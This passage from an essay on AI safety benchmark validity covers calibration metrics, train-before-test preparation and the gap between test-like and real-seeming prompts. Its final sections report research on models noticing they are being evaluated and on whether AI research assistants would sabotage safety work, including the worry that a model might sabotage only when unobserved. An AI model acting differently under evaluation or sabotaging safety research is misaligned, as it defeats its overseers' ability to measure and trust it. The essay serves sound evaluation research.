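Ren and colleagues found that across chat models on MMLU, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while RMS calibration error had a 20.1% correlation. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%. The cross-model correlations and the single-model comparison are both correct for the Brier score. Accuracy varies enough across models to determine most of the ranking, but an intervention on one model's confidence doesn't change its accuracy.

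### Should researchers rely on holding the model fixed?

People could keep using a score like this if they compared it only before and after a change to the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. Early researchers on robustness to corrupted images proposed measures that controlled for general capability, but later researchers gradually moved towards measures that did not. When a safety score becomes popular, developers have a strong incentive to raise it in the easiest way, which may be to train a more capable model. Ren and colleagues therefore prefer measures that control for capability by design, such as RMS calibration error. They concede that researchers commonly hold the model fixed when studying out-of-distribution detection, the recognition of inputs unlike the training data.

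This is a good argument against publishing Brier scores as a safety ranking, but a weaker one against using them to evaluate a method, since an experiment that holds the model fixed is just as sound if other people later ignore that condition. The concession about out-of-distribution detection also suggests that a research field can maintain the norm. A benchmark's makers could publish only changes from a named starting model, which would at least make misleading comparisons harder.

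Removing capability from a measure can also remove information about how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Two models could both be right 60% of the time, where one gives 60% confidence for every answer and the other gives 90% for half its answers and 30% for the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Both have zero calibration error, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to trust. Their Brier scores differ, at 0.24 for the first and 0.15 for the second. An evaluator checking whether a model's warnings are useful would need both calibration and this ability to separate answers, and reporting the two separately would avoid most of the dispute.

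### Giving every model the same preparation

Researchers can also intervene on every model in a comparison. A model that has practised a benchmark's type of task may outrank a more capable model that is less familiar with it. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and others proposed "train-before-test", in which every model receives relevant training before the test.

If familiarity is specific to each benchmark, equalizing it across models should make related benchmarks agree better. Suppose ability accounts for 36% of the variation in each of two scores, familiarity with that benchmark for 49%, and error for the rest. The scores correlate at 0.36. If preparation makes all models equally familiar with both tasks, the correlation rises to 0.36/0.51, or about 0.71, although no model has gained any ability.

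Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tried this with mathematics. They used reinforcement learning to train each model first on one question with a known answer, and then on the benchmark's other questions without the answers, where they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. Before this training, the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MathQA ranked the models very differently. Afterwards their rankings were much more similar, and two benchmarks that had already agreed still did.

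Preparation also changed the apparent benefit of fine-tuning. In published results, variants of one 7-billion-parameter model that were fine-tuned for reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the original. When all the models received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared, though a variant trained on a much stronger model's output kept its lead. Wang and Heckel conclude that much of the reported gain came from familiarity. Their preparation used the test's own questions, which could have inflated the scores, but models did nearly as well on questions left out of the training. The older approach of training on worked examples is more sensitive to the choice of data. On one benchmark, accuracy varied by more than 16 points depending on the examples used.

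These results concern ability, which preparation is supposed to reveal. A safety benchmark often measures what a model tends to do, and preparation can change that. Rewarding a model's most common answer would be a particularly poor choice for a refusal benchmark, because a model that refused a request 60% of the time would learn to refuse it almost always, while one that refused it 40% of the time would learn to comply. Fine-tuning on harmless text can also change a model's behaviour. Fraser and colleagues found that it made models fulfil more harmful requests.

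A safer version would familiarise models only with the answer format. Before a multiple-choice test of refusal, for example, every model could see a few multiple-choice questions about geography. If two refusal benchmarks with different formats then ranked the models more similarly, unfamiliar formats probably caused some of the earlier disagreement. The researcher would still need to use a test in another format to confirm that the examples had not changed how often the models refused.

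### Ranking, judging a method and predicting deployment

A buyer choosing the safest of several models needs evidence about differences between models, which means correlations across enough models like the ones on offer. In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues at first found a correlation of −0.64 between AgentHarm and R-Judge specificity across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. The correlation between R-Judge specificity and MMLU fell from 0.85 to 0.16 as the sample grew from nine models to 20. The buyer could not have learned which of these rankings to use from an experiment showing that a benchmark responds to a steering vector in one model.

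For a developer who wants to know whether a new training method makes a model safer, comparing the model with an unchanged copy matters more than comparing it with other models. A benchmark can be useful for this even if it ranks models badly, as the Brier score does. *EvalSafetyGap* says the same of benchmarks in general, that a test unsuitable as a broad label can still be valuable if it is sensitive to a meaningful intervention. But the developer also has to know what else the method changed. In the steering experiments on over-refusal, the steered models would have passed checks on general knowledge and ordinary harmful requests, and the loss of safety appeared only under jailbreaks.

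Predicting behaviour in deployment is harder, because both kinds of evidence usually come from tests. Yu and colleagues found that 68% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed used isolated, single-turn exchanges. Two such benchmarks could correlate strongly and respond to the same interventions, yet reveal little about a model that works for hours with tools. Nayan and colleagues recommend testing each model on matched prompts that look more and less like an evaluation, and reporting the gap:

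safety validity gap = |score in one context − score in the other|

In the models tested, compliance with harmful requests differed by an average of 5.8 points between the original requests and the same requests described as real. Repeating identical harmless prompts produced an average gap of only 0.14 points, so random variation in the procedure explains little of the difference. A small gap would be reassuring only if the models interpreted the less test-like prompts as ordinary use.

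*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI research assistants would sabotage safety research. The researchers took tasks that staff at the UK AI Security Institute had given to a coding agent and ran them again in a simulated environment. When they showed models one real and one simulated record, even the best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the environment was fairly realistic. But the models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real use, so the tasks themselves must have contained some signs of a test.

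Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it, while a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. The researchers note that if real tasks prompted such thoughts equally often, the evaluation could still represent deployment reasonably well. They also accept that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident nobody will catch it.
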